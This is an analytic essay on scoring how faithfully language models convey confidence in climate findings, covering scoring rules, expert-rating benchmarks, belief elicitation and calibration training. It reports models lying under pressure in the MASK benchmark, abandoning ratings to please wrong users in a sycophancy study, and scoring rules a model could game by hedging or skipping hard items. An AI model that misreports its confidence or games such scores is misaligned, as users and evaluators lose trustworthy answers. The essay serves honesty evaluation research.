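Confidence levels have an order but no numbers, so an evaluator needs a score that uses the order. The usual choice is the ranked probability score. It turns the scale into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the experts' rating "very low"? Is it "low" or below? Is it "medium" or below? Is it "high" or below? The model's answer implies a probability for each question, and the ranked probability score is the average of the resulting Brier scores. For *K* levels,

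RPS = [(*P*₁ − *R*₁)² + … + (*P*ₖ₋₁ − *R*ₖ₋₁)²] / (*K* − 1),

with *k* = *K* in the subscripts. Each *P* is the probability that the model puts on that level or a lower one. Each *R* is 1 if the experts' rating is at that level or lower, and 0 otherwise.

Here is the calculation for a finding that the experts rated "medium" on the IPCC's five-level scale:

| Answer | Very low | Low or below | Medium or below | High or below | RPS |
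|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experts' rating: medium* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half medium, half high | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half high, half very high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Very high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the experts said "medium", an answer of "very high" gets twice the penalty of "high" because it is twice as far from their answer. Splitting the probability evenly between "medium" and "high" gets a quarter of the penalty for putting it all on "high". An ordinary Brier score summed over the five categories would penalize "high" and "very high" equally.

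The probabilities in this score describe the model's uncertainty about which confidence level the experts chose, not about whether the finding is true. A model that is certain the experts chose "medium" puts all its probability on that level, even though the rating itself expresses limited confidence in the finding.

The score is proper because the score for each yes-or-no question is proper. If a model assigns equal probability to "medium" and "high", its expected score is 0.0625 if it reports that split and 0.125 if it names only one of them, where lower is better.

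Published versions of the score differ in scale. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) divides by *K* − 1, as above, so the worst possible score is 1. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) doesn't divide. It uses the score to compare 19 small and mid-sized open models with ratings from the US National Climate Assessment, which has four confidence levels, so the worst possible score is 3.

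Galdran points out that an answer can score worse despite putting more probability on the correct level. Suppose there are three levels and the middle one is correct. An answer of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.09, while an answer of 45%, 50% and 5% scores 0.1025, which is worse. Galdran's fix is to average the unsquared gaps and then square the average. This reverses the ranking of the two answers, but the new score isn't proper. If a model really believes 30%, 40% and 30%, its expected score is 0.186 for reporting those probabilities and 0.15, which is better, for claiming to be certain of the middle level. Galdran designed the fix for grading medical images, where it performed well, but an honesty test shouldn't use a score that rewards false certainty.

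Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, makes the more basic criticism that sensitivity to distance may not be valuable at all. In two simulation experiments, a logarithmic score that ignores the order of outcomes did better than the ranked probability score. The criticism is fair for match results, but with expert ratings, distance is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If the experts' rating is "medium", a reader told "very high" is more misled than one told "high".

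A harder problem is that the score penalizes every step equally. The evaluator is therefore assuming that the step from "low" to "medium" equals the step from "high" to "very high", which the IPCC has never said. An evaluator who rejects this assumption can give some of the yes-or-no questions more weight, and the score stays proper.

### Accuracy, kappa, bias and slope

Many evaluations ask for a single confidence level and use simpler measures. The main example is *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), a set of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment with their confidence levels. A model sees a sentence with the rating removed and has to name the level. The test set has 300 sentences: 50 rated "low", 100 "medium", 100 "high" and 50 "very high". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth left out "very low" because it hardly ever appears in the reports.

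Exact-match accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model names the right level. It doesn't measure how far off the wrong answers were, or whether they were too high or too low. It also depends heavily on the mix of ratings. With four levels, random guessing gets 25%, but a model that answers "high" to every CLIMATEX test sentence gets 33.3%. Koneru and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as competitive when it sees only the claim, but its 52.9% accuracy is below the 53.9% that a model would get by answering "high" to all 770 claims in their data.

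Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). To find *p*ₑ, the evaluator multiplies the share of claims that the experts put at each level by the share that the model put there, and adds up the products. A model that puts every claim at the same level gets a kappa of 0, because its observed agreement equals its chance agreement.

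Some published kappas use a different *p*ₑ. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reran CLIMATEX on newer models and fixed chance agreement at 25%. Under that formula, always answering "high" gets a kappa of 11.1%, so the 11.2% they report for Google's Gemma Instruct 7B need not indicate any skill.

Kappa also depends on the mix of ratings. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on 90 of 100 claims, and both use only "medium" and "high". If both rate 50 claims "high", kappa is 0.80. If both rate 90 claims "high", kappa is 0.44. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that a worse classifier can even get a higher kappa than a better one on the same data. Ordinary kappa also ignores the order of the levels. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises disagreements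 by their squared distance, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that it too can change when the mix of categories does. Neither version shows whether a model overstates or understates the experts' confidence.

Average bias shows the direction of a model's errors. Lacombe and colleagues number the confidence levels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and subtract the experts' number from the model's, so a positive average means overstatement. But errors in opposite directions cancel. In their 2023 test, GPT-4, now a very old model, had a bias of only +0.08 when given four worked examples, even though it rated "low" findings 1.06 levels too high on average and "very high" findings 1.02 levels too low.

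The slope of the line through the model's average answer at each level of expert confidence measures how far the model's ratings rise when the experts' do. A perfect model has a slope of 1, and a model that always gives the same answer has a slope of 0. GPT-4's slope was 0.32. The slope doesn't change if every rating is too high or too low by the same amount, and because it uses averages, it doesn't measure how much individual answers vary around them.

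Five imaginary models taking the 300-sentence CLIMATEX test illustrate how the measures interact. The ranked probability score here uses four levels and has a maximum of 1, and bias is averaged over sentences.

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Kappa | Bias | Slope | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers "high" | 33.3% | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Gives the test's overall mix of ratings every time | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0.176 |
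| One level too high whenever possible | 16.7% | −0.11 | +0.83 | 0.7 | 0.278 |
| Never uses the extremes: "low" becomes "medium", "very high" becomes "high" | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.111 |

The model that answers one level too high has the worst accuracy and kappa in the table, but it distinguishes strong findings from weak ones better than every other model except the perfect one. A simple correction would fix most of its errors. No correction would help the model that always answers "high", even though the two models have the same ranked probability score. An evaluator who published only one column of the table would miss this difference.

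The third row is the baseline that other models should beat on the ranked probability score. That model gives the same answer for every claim, the overall frequency of each rating, and still does much better than always answering "high". The baseline has to use the frequencies in the actual test set. In Koneru and colleagues' data, on their undivided scale, always answering "high" scores 0.48 and always giving the overall frequencies scores 0.37.

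Evaluators need a different baseline if the model can look up the rating. ForecastBench includes the market price in the prompt, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what forecasters would have scored by submitting that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Under the expert standard, a model that correctly repeats a rating deserves full marks, but this tests whether it can find and report an assessment, not whether it can answer from memory. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on CLIMATEX from 48.7% to 89.3%, so evaluators should report results with and without search separately.

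### Turning prose into a rating

CLIMATEX and the test by Koneru and colleagues both use fixed answer choices instead of free text. The CLIMATEX prompt allows only the name of a confidence level or "I don't know". Koneru and colleagues calculate the probability the model assigns to each of four answer letters. This gives a full distribution for the ranked probability score but requires access to the model's internal numbers. Both methods test whether a model can identify the experts' rating when asked for it. A model might do that well and still write "the circulation will not collapse" when a user asks an ordinary question.

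To score ordinary answers, someone has to convert prose into a rating. Human annotators are the obvious choice. Several should rate each answer without seeing the experts' rating, which could influence how they read a vague phrase. For thousands of answers, an evaluator will probably want to use a language model instead.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows why such a grader needs checking. The study tested 21 models as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a common test of this kind, each judge's raw agreement with people was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Two judges were each nearly consistent across repeated runs but were strongly biased by which answer came first. A judge's rank on one test also poorly predicted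 its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Rating hedges is a different task, so an evaluator should test the grader on hedged scientific answers and not rely on its general reputation.

The grader can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which also uses a model as a judge, handles this well by comparing the judge's weighted kappa with the ten values obtained by pairing up five human annotators. The measured agreement also depends on which human judgement counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

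Even an unbiased grader adds noise. If the errors in its numerical readings of a model's phrases have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the expected squared distance rises by 0.0025, which is more than the 0.0016 penalty for saying 99% when the experts said 95%. The evaluator therefore can't make fine distinctions near the top of the scale without averaging over many answers or several graders. When a phrase is ambiguous, the grader can split its reading between two levels, and the ranked probability score can still be computed.

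The grader should also record whose confidence an answer expresses. A model might correctly report that the IPCC has medium confidence in a finding, then openly disagree, saying that newer evidence makes a stronger conclusion reasonable. The grader should give it full marks under this standard for reporting the IPCC's confidence and assess the disagreement under one of the other standards.

Answers with no qualifier need their own rule, because treating them as missing would be too generous. On the likelihood scale, an evaluator can treat them as "virtually certain" or higher. On the confidence scale, the nearest level is "very high", but the IPCC also states some findings as plain fact, so adding "fact" as a sixth category above "very high" would be more accurate. An unqualified answer to a "medium" finding would then be three levels away and score 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it were graded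 as "very high".

The test set must then include findings that the experts stated as fact. CLIMATEX has none, because Lacombe and colleagues selected only sentences that end with a confidence level in brackets. On a free-text version of that test, an unhedged statement could never be the right answer, so a model could improve its score by hedging everything, including the finding that humans have warmed the climate.

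Refusals need a different scoring rule from bare assertions, and some rules can reward a model for not answering. ForecastBench originally replaced a missing forecast on a market question with the crowd's forecast. Replacing a missing rating with the experts' rating would likewise give a refusal a perfect score. Lacombe and colleagues (2023) dropped refusals from the average, which lets a model skip the claims it finds hard. This removed at most 4% of their answers, but an evaluator should publish the share removed. It would be fairer to score each refusal as if the model had given the test's overall mix of ratings, since that gives the model no credit for knowing about the particular claim.

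### Whether overstatement should cost more

Whether overstatement or understatement does more harm depends on the claim, so a heavier penalty for overstatement isn't always justified. If a model exaggerates the experts' confidence that the Atlantic circulation won't collapse, a harbour planner may prepare too little. A city may also prepare too little if the model plays down the experts' finding that each half-degree of warming brings more extreme heat. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors about a related choice between wording a finding to minimise false alarms and wording it to minimise missed dangers, since each emphasises different information.

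Penalizing overstatement more than understatement also changes which answer a model should give. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the experts having rated a finding "high" and 40% to "medium", and it must name one level. If both errors carry a penalty of one point per level, the expected penalty is 0.4 points for "high" and 0.6 for "medium", so the model should answer "high". If the penalty for overstatement is doubled, the expected penalty for "high" rises to 0.8, and the model should answer "medium" even though it assigns that answer only a 40% chance of being right. It should answer "high" only when it assigns that rating a probability above two-thirds, so training on this score would teach it to understate systematically.

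An evaluator can treat the two errors differently without this side effect by choosing another proper score. The logarithmic score is harder on exaggeration near the top of the scale than squared distance is. If the true chance is 95%, the avoidable penalty for answering 60% is 8 times the penalty for answering 99% under the logarithmic score, and 77 times under squared distance. The two scores can also disagree about which forecast is better. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true chance is 70%, and an answer of 79% has a better expected Brier score than an answer of 60% but a worse expected logarithmic score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) rightly calls the choice among proper scores a value judgement.

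For confidence levels, the evaluator can put extra weight on particular boundaries, such as the one between "high" and "very high". A model then gets a larger penalty when its answer and the experts' fall on opposite sides of that boundary. The penalty applies in both directions, so a model still does best by reporting what it thinks the experts said.

Unless the evaluator knows how people will use the answers, the better default is to penalize overstatement and understatement equally and also report a separate average for each. In the table of imaginary models, the model that never uses the extremes has an average bias of zero because its overstatement and understatement, each averaging 0.17 levels per claim, cancel out.

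## Scoring against the model's own belief

Comparing a model's confidence with that of experts can show that the two differ, but not that the model is dishonest, because honesty depends on whether speakers say what they believe. If a model is almost sure that the Atlantic circulation won't collapse abruptly this century and tells a user so, it has reported its belief honestly, even if that belief is wrong.

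A mistaken model needs better evidence or a better way of weighing it, but more climate data wouldn't fix a model that reports 99% confidence when it is only 70% sure. The belief standard also requires no answer key, so an evaluator can apply it to claims about 2100, questions that no panel has assessed, and a model that has better information than the panel.

The main objection to this standard is that it is easy to meet. A model that is 99% sure of everything and says so gets a perfect score, and a harbour planner who relies on it is as badly misled as if it had lied. Training on this standard alone could also raise the score by inflating the model's internal confidence to match its language. Evaluators who use the standard still need to measure separately whether the model's beliefs are well founded.

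### Belief, statement and rating

The IPCC has medium confidence in the Atlantic finding. Suppose a model's own confidence is either moderate, similar to the IPCC's, or close to certainty, and that the model can express either level.

| Model's own confidence | What it tells the user | Judged against its belief | Judged against the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | "I'm moderately confident it won't collapse abruptly" | Honest | Matches |
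| Moderate | "It almost certainly won't" | Overstates | Overstates |
| Near-certain | "It almost certainly won't" | Honest | Overstates |
| Near-certain | "I'm moderately confident it won't" | Understates | Matches |

The second and third models give the same answer, so a grader who sees only the text can't tell the dishonest one from the mistaken one.

The last model in the table repeats the IPCC's rating although its own confidence is different. It would get full marks in a comparison with the IPCC, and its user gets sensible guidance, but it has misreported its own confidence. If a model has the IPCC's rating and treats the IPCC as reliable, its confidence should move towards medium, which would make it the first model in the table. The last row therefore covers only a model that has taken the rating into account, still has a different confidence, and reports the IPCC's rating as its own.

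Training on expert ratings could produce this behaviour, because it rewards the model for matching the experts' wording whatever the model believes. That would be a problem even if the IPCC were always right, since a model that has learned to repeat official opinions may also repeat other official opinions that are wrong.

### Separating two assertions by attribution

Much of this difficulty goes away if the model says whose confidence it is reporting. "The IPCC gives this medium confidence" is a claim about a document, so a model can be 99% sure of it while being quite unsure what the ocean will do. A grader can check that claim against the published report. If the model also says "I think an abrupt collapse is very unlikely", it is making a separate claim about the ocean, which the grader can compare with the model's own confidence.

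Attribution also helps to classify the answer that "scientists are virtually certain" there will be no abrupt collapse, which overstates the scientists' confidence. The answer is an error if the model misremembered their rating, but dishonest if the model knew the rating and inflated it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith draw a related distinction between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's views, such as a line in a persuasive essay the user requested, and it doesn't violate honesty norms. They also let Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. By the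 same reasoning, a model can give the IPCC's rating to a user who asks for it without adding its own opinion.

It is less clear what the model should do if the user only asks whether the circulation will collapse. An attributed answer alone suggests that the model agrees with the IPCC. If it disagrees, the answer may give the user a false impression even if every word is accurate. Askell and Carlsmith count misleading implicature as deception, but they also allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself, so a grader could defend either mark. The practical solution is to ask a second question, "And what do you think?", and score the reply. Otherwise a model could avoid this standard by attributing every claim to someone else.

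### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated in both what it believes and what it says. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's uncertainty to follow from evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want it to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The wording was the same in the January edition and in the web version as of May 2026.

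If a Claude model judged that the evidence justified more than medium confidence in the Atlantic finding, it would be following this guidance by saying so, but it would lose marks on a test scored only on IPCC ratings. The model should still give weight to the IPCC's judgement, which is itself strong evidence. It also can't avoid the problem by hedging everything, because Askell and Carlsmith treat deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

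OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now follows five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

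As a rule of thumb, the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more cautious when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Models should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. A test that requires a numerical confidence estimate therefore measures something this edition doesn't ask for by default.

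That edition also ranks the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends on whether the answer is true, and an evaluator who turned it into evenly spaced points would get a strange result. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected scores are

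- 4*p* for a confident answer,
- 1 + 2*p* for a hedged answer,
- 2 for no answer.

Answering confidently, hedging, and staying silent have the same expected score when *p* is 50%. The confident answer is best above 50% and silence is best below it, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and 83%. This isn't a flaw in OpenAI's document, which ranks the outcomes without assigning points. But an evaluator who wants honest hedges has to penalize confident errors more heavily.

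Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Spec.

### Estimating what a model believes

To score an answer against a belief, an evaluator needs to measure the belief separately from the answer. There are three common methods.

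The first is repeated sampling. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers say that the circulation won't collapse, the estimate is 85%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. This works on any model, but the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a model choosing between two one-word answers picks one of them 80% of the time at the standard temperature, halving the temperature raises that to about 94%. At zero, the model always gives the same answer.

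Agreement between samples can also be a poor guide to certainty. A model that replies "probably not, though the evidence is limited" twenty times is consistent without being certain. This matters for IPCC findings because a model may have memorised the sentence from the report and repeat it in every sample.

Token probabilities avoid the sampling noise. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so an evaluator can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". But the probability of a word can differ from the model's confidence in a claim. A model that is sure there will be no collapse may divide its probability among "no", "unlikely" and "scientists". Comparing only the permitted answers hides this. If a model gives 2% to one permitted answer, 1% to another and 97% to words outside the list, rescaling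 the permitted answers to total 100% gives 67% and 33%.

The third method uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading the question and producing the answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states for statements known to be true or false, and then apply it to new statements. A probe could in principle reveal that a model's answer contradicts information in its hidden states. But the probe learns whatever separates the true training statements from the false ones, which might be how familiar a sentence is rather than whether it is true. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that models store information about their confidence before stating it. A probe could look for that information, though it need not be the belief that drives the answer.

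These methods disagree because the first measures how stable the answer is, the second which word the model favours next, and the third what information is available inside the model. Suppose they give 100%, 90% and 70% for the Atlantic finding. A model that states 90% has understated its belief by the first measure, reported it exactly by the second and overstated it by the third. A charge of dishonesty is safest when the stated confidence is above all the estimates or below all of them.

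### How faithfully models express uncertainty

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) used repeated sampling to score how well a model's wording matches its confidence. They rated each assertion in an answer from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, meaning how sure the wording sounds, and measured the model's confidence by how rarely its other samples contradicted the assertion. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between the two. An assertion with no hedging has a decisiveness of 1, so if 15% of the samples contradict it, it scores 0.85.

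Models answer easy questions consistently, so a model that always sounds sure could do well just because the questions are easy. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues give equal weight to every level of confidence, so that a model that always sounds completely sure scores 0.5. They found that the models of the time conveyed their uncertainty poorly.

By the same arithmetic, a model that gives every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, even though its hedges carry no information about its confidence. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the model's wording becomes more decisive as its confidence rises.

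*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to a wider range of models, datasets and prompts. Most models still failed, and standard prompts asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Some methods for calibrating confidence against the facts made faithfulness worse. This can happen because a model that learns to hedge on a topic where it is often wrong may also hedge answers it gives every time it is asked.

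The proposed remedy was a set of prompts based on human metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The prompts improved faithfulness, measured as agreement with one estimate of the model's belief, by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time. The 2026 experiments by Xia and colleagues point to the same problem, since the models' stated confidence hardly changed between answers that contradicted each other.

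### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its roughly 1,500 human-written examples includes a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth would be awkward. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes about the same matter.

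The researchers then measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the known truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the neutral answer. A model that is wrong in both conversations is inaccurate but has not lied. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model has no stable belief to contradict, so the researchers don't count its statement as a lie.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models of early 2025 often lied under pressure. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown this.

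MASK checks for statements that contradict a model's belief, so it would not catch a model that is moderately confident in a finding but calls it almost certain. An evaluator could adapt it by asking for the model's confidence in both the neutral and pressured conversations and scoring the difference. But a model that misreported its confidence in the same way both times would still pass, because the neutral answer is also self-reported.

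### User pressure and the US climate assessment

Koneru and colleagues tested how pressure from a user changes a model's rating of climate findings. They used 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth US National Climate Assessments. A language model split longer findings into single claims, which an expert co-author then checked. The assessment authors had rated their confidence as "very high" for 172 claims, "high" for 415, "medium" for 170 and "low" for 13. Always answering "high" would therefore match their rating 53.9% of the time, which is the baseline mentioned earlier.

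The 19 models were small, with between 0.27 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Each saw the claims with four amounts of context:

- the claim alone;
- the claim and a description of the evidence;
- both of these and a description of research gaps;
- all of these and the authors' explanation of their confidence.

The last of these normally contains the rating itself, so it tests reading more than judgement.

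The researchers combined each amount of context with a neutral question and with three kinds of pressure, making 16 conditions. To apply pressure, the user either claimed to know the field and stated a rating, objected to the model's rating and asked if it was sure, or said that several researchers disagreed with it. The user was always as wrong as possible, giving "low" for "high" and "very high" findings and "very high" for the rest.

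With the claim alone, an appeal to other researchers cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but the sceptical challenge cut it to 14.7%. The table shows accuracy under the appeal to other researchers as the context grows.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
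| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Always "high" | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

The first two models held up better under pressure when they saw the evidence. The other two did worse with the evidence, and worse still when they also saw the research gaps. Even with the authors' explanation in the prompt, both scored below a model that always answers "high". The ranked probability score also worsened under the most damaging kinds of pressure, so the models' answers were wrong more often and also further from the experts' rating.

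Larger models did not consistently resist pressure better. When the prompt contained only the claim and the appeal to other researchers, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B all scored 0.0%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 36%, rising to 66.5% with full context. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% with and without pressure, probably because it gave nearly the same answer every time rather than because it resisted the pressure. Always answering "high" would have produced a score within two or three claims of that.

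The design rewards stubbornness, because the user is never right. It also leaks information about the answer. A model that noticed the pattern could answer "high" whenever the user said "low", and "medium" whenever the user said "very high", and score 76% without reading the claims. A fairer test would include users who are right, so that a model has to tell good objections from bad ones.

### Misreporting or a changed belief

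A model that switches from "high" to "low" under pressure may be misreporting its belief to please the user, but it may also have changed its mind or be following an instruction. The last possibility is serious here because all three pressure prompts that Koneru and colleagues print end with "Please rate it accordingly". A model that complies might be treating the rating as the user's choice. That would be a weak excuse, since the user appears to want a real assessment and would probably take the answer as one, but it isn't the same fault as volunteering a false opinion.

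A model can also reasonably change its mind when a user says that researchers doubt a finding, since the remark is some evidence against the finding. Suppose the model gives 80% to a rating of "high" and 5% to "low". For "low" to overtake "high", the user's remark would have to be more than 16 times as likely if the right rating were "low" as if it were "high". An unsupported remark from a stranger is rarely such strong evidence.

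Llama and Gemma became less accurate when they saw the research gaps, which fits either account. A list of gaps is a real reason for lower confidence, but it could also make a compliant model more likely to agree with the user. The existing data could help distinguish these explanations, because the user pushed towards "very high" on 183 of the claims. If the gaps moved the models towards "low" even on those claims, the models were responding to the text, whereas a shift towards whatever the user had said would mean they were responding to the user.

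Honest updating is least plausible when the prompt includes the authors' explanation, because what a user has heard from other researchers can't change what is written in the assessment. Koneru and colleagues still found shifts towards the user's answer in that condition, which suggests obedience or misreporting but doesn't show which.

The models' token probabilities can't show whether the models believed their answers, because in this experiment the probabilities are the answers, not a separate measure of belief. Gemma-3-4B concentrated its probability on a narrow part of the scale in every condition, including the one where it scored 0.0%. This shows that it strongly favored a wrong answer, but not that it believed it.

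The same caution applies to the results for reasoning models. Koneru and colleagues numbered the four levels from 0 to 3 and used the variance to measure how widely each model spread its probability over them. A 90–10 split between neighbouring levels has a variance of 0.09, and an even split has a variance of 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.067 to 0.093, while a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranged from 0.205 to 0.285. The second model may have been less certain, or more prone to hedging. It also had to answer with a single letter, without first writing out its reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how reasoning models behave in normal use.

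A better experiment would drop the final instruction and vary how credible the user is, since a model that is updating its belief should shift its rating further for a climate scientist than for someone who gives no reasons. The evaluator would then ask, in the same conversation, which rating the published assessment gives. If the model returns to "high", its belief about the rating had not changed when it answered "low". If it repeats "low", the evaluator would need a measure that doesn't depend on what the model says, such as a probe trained on other findings.

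## Scoring against what the reader comes to believe

A model can state its confidence honestly, in the IPCC's exact words, and still leave a harbour planner with the wrong idea of the risk. The best argument for this standard is that people mostly ask a model questions to form a belief or make a decision, so an evaluator should measure the belief or decision that the answer produces. Such a test also picks up the effects of length, tone and detail, which a grader looking only for hedging words would miss.

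An evaluator who measures the reader's belief still needs something to compare it with. Most of the research below uses the truth. For a finding about the year 2100, the evaluator would have to use the expert rating instead and check whether readers end up about as sure as the experts were.

### How linguistic calibration works

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers enable readers to make calibrated forecasts. The test has four steps:

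1. A user makes an open-ended request, such as a paragraph on a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship.
2. The model writes the paragraph and says how sure it is of its claims.
3. A reader later meets a related question (which book is it?) and uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability.
4. The evaluator scores the reader's forecast against the right answer.

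In this example, their trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5%, and all other books combined 5%. A reader who adopts those figures assigns 75% to the right answer, *Treasure Island*. The model's reward is the natural logarithm of that probability, −0.29, which is the logarithmic score from earlier with its sign reversed. If the right answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. To avoid infinite losses during training, the researchers treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the reward can't fall below about −9.2.

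The logarithmic score is proper, so the expected reward is highest when the reader's forecast equals the true probabilities. But the reader makes the forecast and the model gets the reward, so the model has to learn which words lead the reader to the right probability. Calibration in this sense depends on the reader, so the same paragraph can be calibrated for one person and misleading for another.

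Band and colleagues also connect these forecasts to decisions. If a reader's forecasts are fully calibrated, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss does at least as well, on average, as any other rule for turning the forecasts into actions. If only the probability of the reader's top answer is calibrated, this guarantee applies only to the choice between giving that answer and saying "I don't know". A planner choosing the height of a sea wall therefore needs fully calibrated forecasts.

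The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. First, they sampled eight paragraphs per request and had another model merge them into one, with each claim's stated confidence based on how often it appeared in the eight. They trained Llama to write paragraphs like these. Then they trained it further using a software reader that listed the possible answers in each paragraph and gave each a probability.

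The researchers then tested the model with human readers on about 1,000 trivia questions. The readers' expected calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for readers of a version trained only to be accurate. Both versions were right about 60% of the time. The improvement partly carried over to biomedical questions, where simulated readers had an error of 0.342 with the calibrated model and 0.620 with the accuracy-only model. An error of 0.342 is still large, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on climate findings.

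The human readers also didn't form beliefs the way readers usually do. The researchers gave them the right answer, told them to read each paragraph literally, and showed them how with examples that contained explicit percentages. Many of the model's own confidence statements were percentages too. The accuracy-trained model's error of 0.404 equals its share of wrong answers, as expected if readers scored every unhedged paragraph as 100% sure. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to write percentages that people can extract, but weaker evidence about what those people would believe.

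### Training against a listener

Some signs of confidence are less explicit than a percentage. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on whether a listener would accept their answers. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, a "speaker" model wrote ten answers, and a "listener" model estimated the probability that it would accept each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text because the listener kept using its own knowledge instead of judging how sure the speaker sounded.

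They then ranked accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as tied for best, rejecting a right answer as next, and accepting a wrong answer as worst. The speaker learned to prefer answers with better outcomes.

Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, before and after this training. The researchers excluded questions the judges knew the answer to, leaving 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The judges accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 afterwards. They accepted nearly as many right answers as before, 30 of 37 compared with 31 of 37. Some of the improvement probably came from the model answering fewer questions, since in a separate automated test the share it didn't answer rose from under 1% to 25%.

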